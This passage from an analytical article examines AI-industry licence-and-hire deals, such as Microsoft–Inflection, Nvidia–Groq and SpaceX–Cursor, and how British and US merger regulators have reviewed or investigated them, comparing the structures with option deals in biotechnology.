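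The April agreements nevertheless had something in common with a licence-and-hire deal. Cursor contributed staff time, data and know-how to SpaceX's models, and most of the $10 billion was a fee for services. If SpaceX had declined to buy Cursor, it would have paid a large sum for access to the start-up's knowledge without owning it, much as Microsoft did with Inflection. Cursor would have been far better off than Inflection, however, because it would have kept its staff. SpaceX would probably not have had to report that outcome for premerger review either, because it would have acquired no shares.

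The merger agreement's ban on licensing important Cursor technology also kept competitors from doing to Cursor what Google had done to Windsurf.

A full purchase is more predictable for employees than a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer chooses whom to hire and the start-up's board decides how to divide the fee. Two engineers with equal shareholdings can therefore end up with very different jobs and pay. In the Groq deal, the board and the buyer treated employees well whether or not they were hired, but a licence-and-hire deal does not require this.

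### The British decision on Inflection

The test in British merger law is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. An enterprise is a set of business activities, which can be part of a company. The CMA therefore did not need to show that Microsoft had bought Inflection. It found that the staff, their know-how and the licence together made it possible for the team to continue its earlier work inside Microsoft. It also wrote that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough by itself to meet this test.

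A second test required the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of a product in the UK, and the deal to increase that share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because it considered Microsoft able to influence OpenAI's policy. With ChatGPT included, the combined share of visits to chatbot websites was above 25%, and Pi added between zero and five percentage points.

The CMA found that it had the power to review the deal, then cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi had very few British users and had not sustained any growth in their number. Inflection promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors did not consider this a serious threat and could copy such features if customers came to value them.

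The decision came 24 weeks after Microsoft announced the hiring. Britain does not require companies to report mergers in advance, so Microsoft broke no rule by going ahead. But if the regulator had found serious harm to competition, it would have had to split off a team that had been working at Microsoft for months.

Germany's competition authority took a similar view of the Inflection deal in November 2024. It regarded the hiring and the licence together as a merger, but had no power to review the deal because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

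### Why US law is harder to apply

The US premerger rules cover purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, but not hiring. In 2026, the basic threshold was $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The FTC has long treated an exclusive patent licence as the purchase of an asset, because it can prevent even the patent's owner from using the patent. A non-exclusive licence normally does not count as a purchase. This explains why the companies stress that their licences are non-exclusive, even when the start-up has few engineers left to use the technology. Meta's non-voting shares in Scale also fall outside the usual filing requirement.

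A separate rule limits this freedom by requiring the agencies to ignore any device companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing and to look at the substance of the deal. Whether the rule applies therefore depends mainly on why the buyer chose the structure. Microsoft told the British regulator that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. If that was its real reason for choosing the structure, the rule would not apply.

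In March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, why the company had not simply bought Groq. They argued that Nvidia had acquired it "in all but name". They also thought the licence would lose value for other companies because the engineers who could have improved the technology now worked for Nvidia.

US agencies have looked into these deals under two administrations:

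- The FTC investigated whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review, and in July 2024 it started an informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept.
- By May 2025, the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI.
- On 15 January 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures". A day later, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would examine acquihires.
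- In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.
- The Justice Department opened an investigation into Nvidia and Groq shortly after they announced their deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The *New York Times* revealed this in September, as Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) recounted.

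None of these inquiries is known to have led to a court case. Reuters added that the Justice Department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. A fine alone would do little to deter such deals. At $50,000 a day from the announcement to the September report, it would come to about $13 million, less than 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay.

The agencies can also challenge a deal that did not need a filing, as the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) pointed out. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. An agency would have to persuade a court that hiring a team and taking a non-exclusive licence amounts to acquiring assets. It would then have to show what the start-up would have become if it had stayed independent.

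The National Association of Attorneys General found some support for such a case in earlier judgments. In 1974, the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger because the acquired company had few uncommitted reserves and would have been a weaker competitor than its past sales suggested. By the same reasoning, a start-up with small sales and excellent engineers could be a stronger competitor than its sales suggest. In 2023, an appeals court accepted that companies developing cancer tests already competed with one another, although only one had begun selling its test.

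Waiting makes such a case harder to win. The FTC sued Meta years after its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost, partly because Meta's services had by then come to resemble TikTok and YouTube. An agency that learns of a licence-and-hire deal from a press release has a similar but smaller disadvantage.

### Avoiding review or helping start-ups?

The buyers' choices are good evidence that they want to avoid review. Nvidia sells about 90% of high-end data centre GPUs, according to Warren and Blumenthal's figures, and Groq's chips were an alternative for some of the same work. Buying Groq openly would very probably have led to a long investigation. SpaceX was a weak competitor in AI coding and had much less to fear from a review. It reported its purchase in the ordinary way and closed it 59 days after signing.

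Nvidia gained little from skipping the basic 30-day wait, because it paid for Groq's licence by 25 January, up to 32 days after the announcement. But it did avoid the risk of a second request, which would have prolonged the review, and perhaps a lawsuit. A long delay is especially harmful to an AI start-up because its engineers may leave and its models quickly become outdated.

Defenders of these deals reply that they can rescue a struggling start-up. Inflection fits this description fairly well. The National Association of Attorneys General called it a formidable early entrant, but the CMA, which had access to internal documents, found that its chatbot, Pi, could not hold on to new users. Groq and Windsurf fit the description badly, since investors had put $750 million into Groq only months before Nvidia's offer, and two large companies wanted Windsurf.

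A better argument for the deals is that they put good technology to use faster. Warren and Blumenthal noted that on 16 March 2026, less than three months after announcing the Groq deal, Nvidia presented a new processor that used Groq's technology. Groq would probably have needed much longer to reach Nvidia's customers by itself. But Nvidia could have built the same processor after an ordinary purchase, so this benefit justifies avoiding review only if the review would have taken too long.

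Customers may also have lost an alternative to Nvidia. OpenAI had been discussing using Groq's chips instead of Nvidia's for some tasks. Warren and Blumenthal, citing Reuters, wrote that those talks ended after the Nvidia deal and that OpenAI then agreed to buy dedicated capacity from Nvidia for running its models. OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway, but a merger review is supposed to examine this kind of lost competition in advance.

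Groq still operates, and it raised new money in 2026 to expand its cloud service, according to *US authorities investigate one of Nvidia's largest AI deals*, a Ukrainian news report. But it now works more closely with Nvidia, which makes it a doubtful competitor.

Economists at Analysis Group, a consultancy, listed reasons for regulators to be cautious. Staff can change jobs anyway, competitors can recruit elsewhere, and hired teams do not always fit into their new company. If regulators were too strict, founders might leave without any deal and investors would get nothing. These arguments are stronger when a company hires a few researchers than when it takes 90% of the staff and the technology.

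*Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) reports that an American Bar Association panel discussed in May 2026 whether US law has a gap at all. The agencies probably have the legal tools to challenge a harmful deal, though no court has confirmed this, but they lack advance notice. Requiring companies to report large licence-and-hire deals would give the agencies that notice without banning the deals. It would have been a small burden on Microsoft, because the British regulator's evidence indicated that the Inflection deal did not harm competition. The law firm Torys (2026) also advised companies to push for clear rules that separate ordinary job changes from harmful consolidation.

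### Options to buy in biotechnology

SpaceX's option is more like deals in the drug industry than deals in software. A biotechnology start-up often has one promising drug and too little money to test it. A large drug company pays for an option to buy the start-up at an agreed price, and the start-up uses the money for a clinical trial. The drug company decides whether to buy the start-up after seeing the results.

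In January 2009, the drug maker Cephalon paid $100 million for the right to buy Ception Therapeutics, which was testing a drug called reslizumab against inflammatory diseases. Cephalon exercised the option the next year for another $250 million. AbbVie paid Alvine Pharmaceuticals $70 million in 2013 for a similar option but did not exercise it after Alvine's coeliac disease treatment failed in a trial.

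Cephalon faced nearly the same calculation as SpaceX. It had already spent the $100 million, so buying Ception made sense if the company was worth more than $250 million. SpaceX would have to pay $10 billion if it didn't buy Cursor, so the $60 billion purchase made sense if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion.

Ception received cash at the start and could keep it whatever Cephalon decided, whereas Cursor initially received computing capacity but no cash. Cursor could accept those terms because it already had $2.7 billion, but a start-up that needs money for its next experiment could not.

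The deal resembles a drug industry option in that the buyer supports a start-up's research before deciding whether to buy it, though with chips instead of trial money. Drug researchers, however, define success before a trial starts, and the results arrive at a roughly predictable time. SpaceX and Cursor published no such standard for their joint model, and they tied the exercise period to SpaceX's stock market listing instead of to any result.
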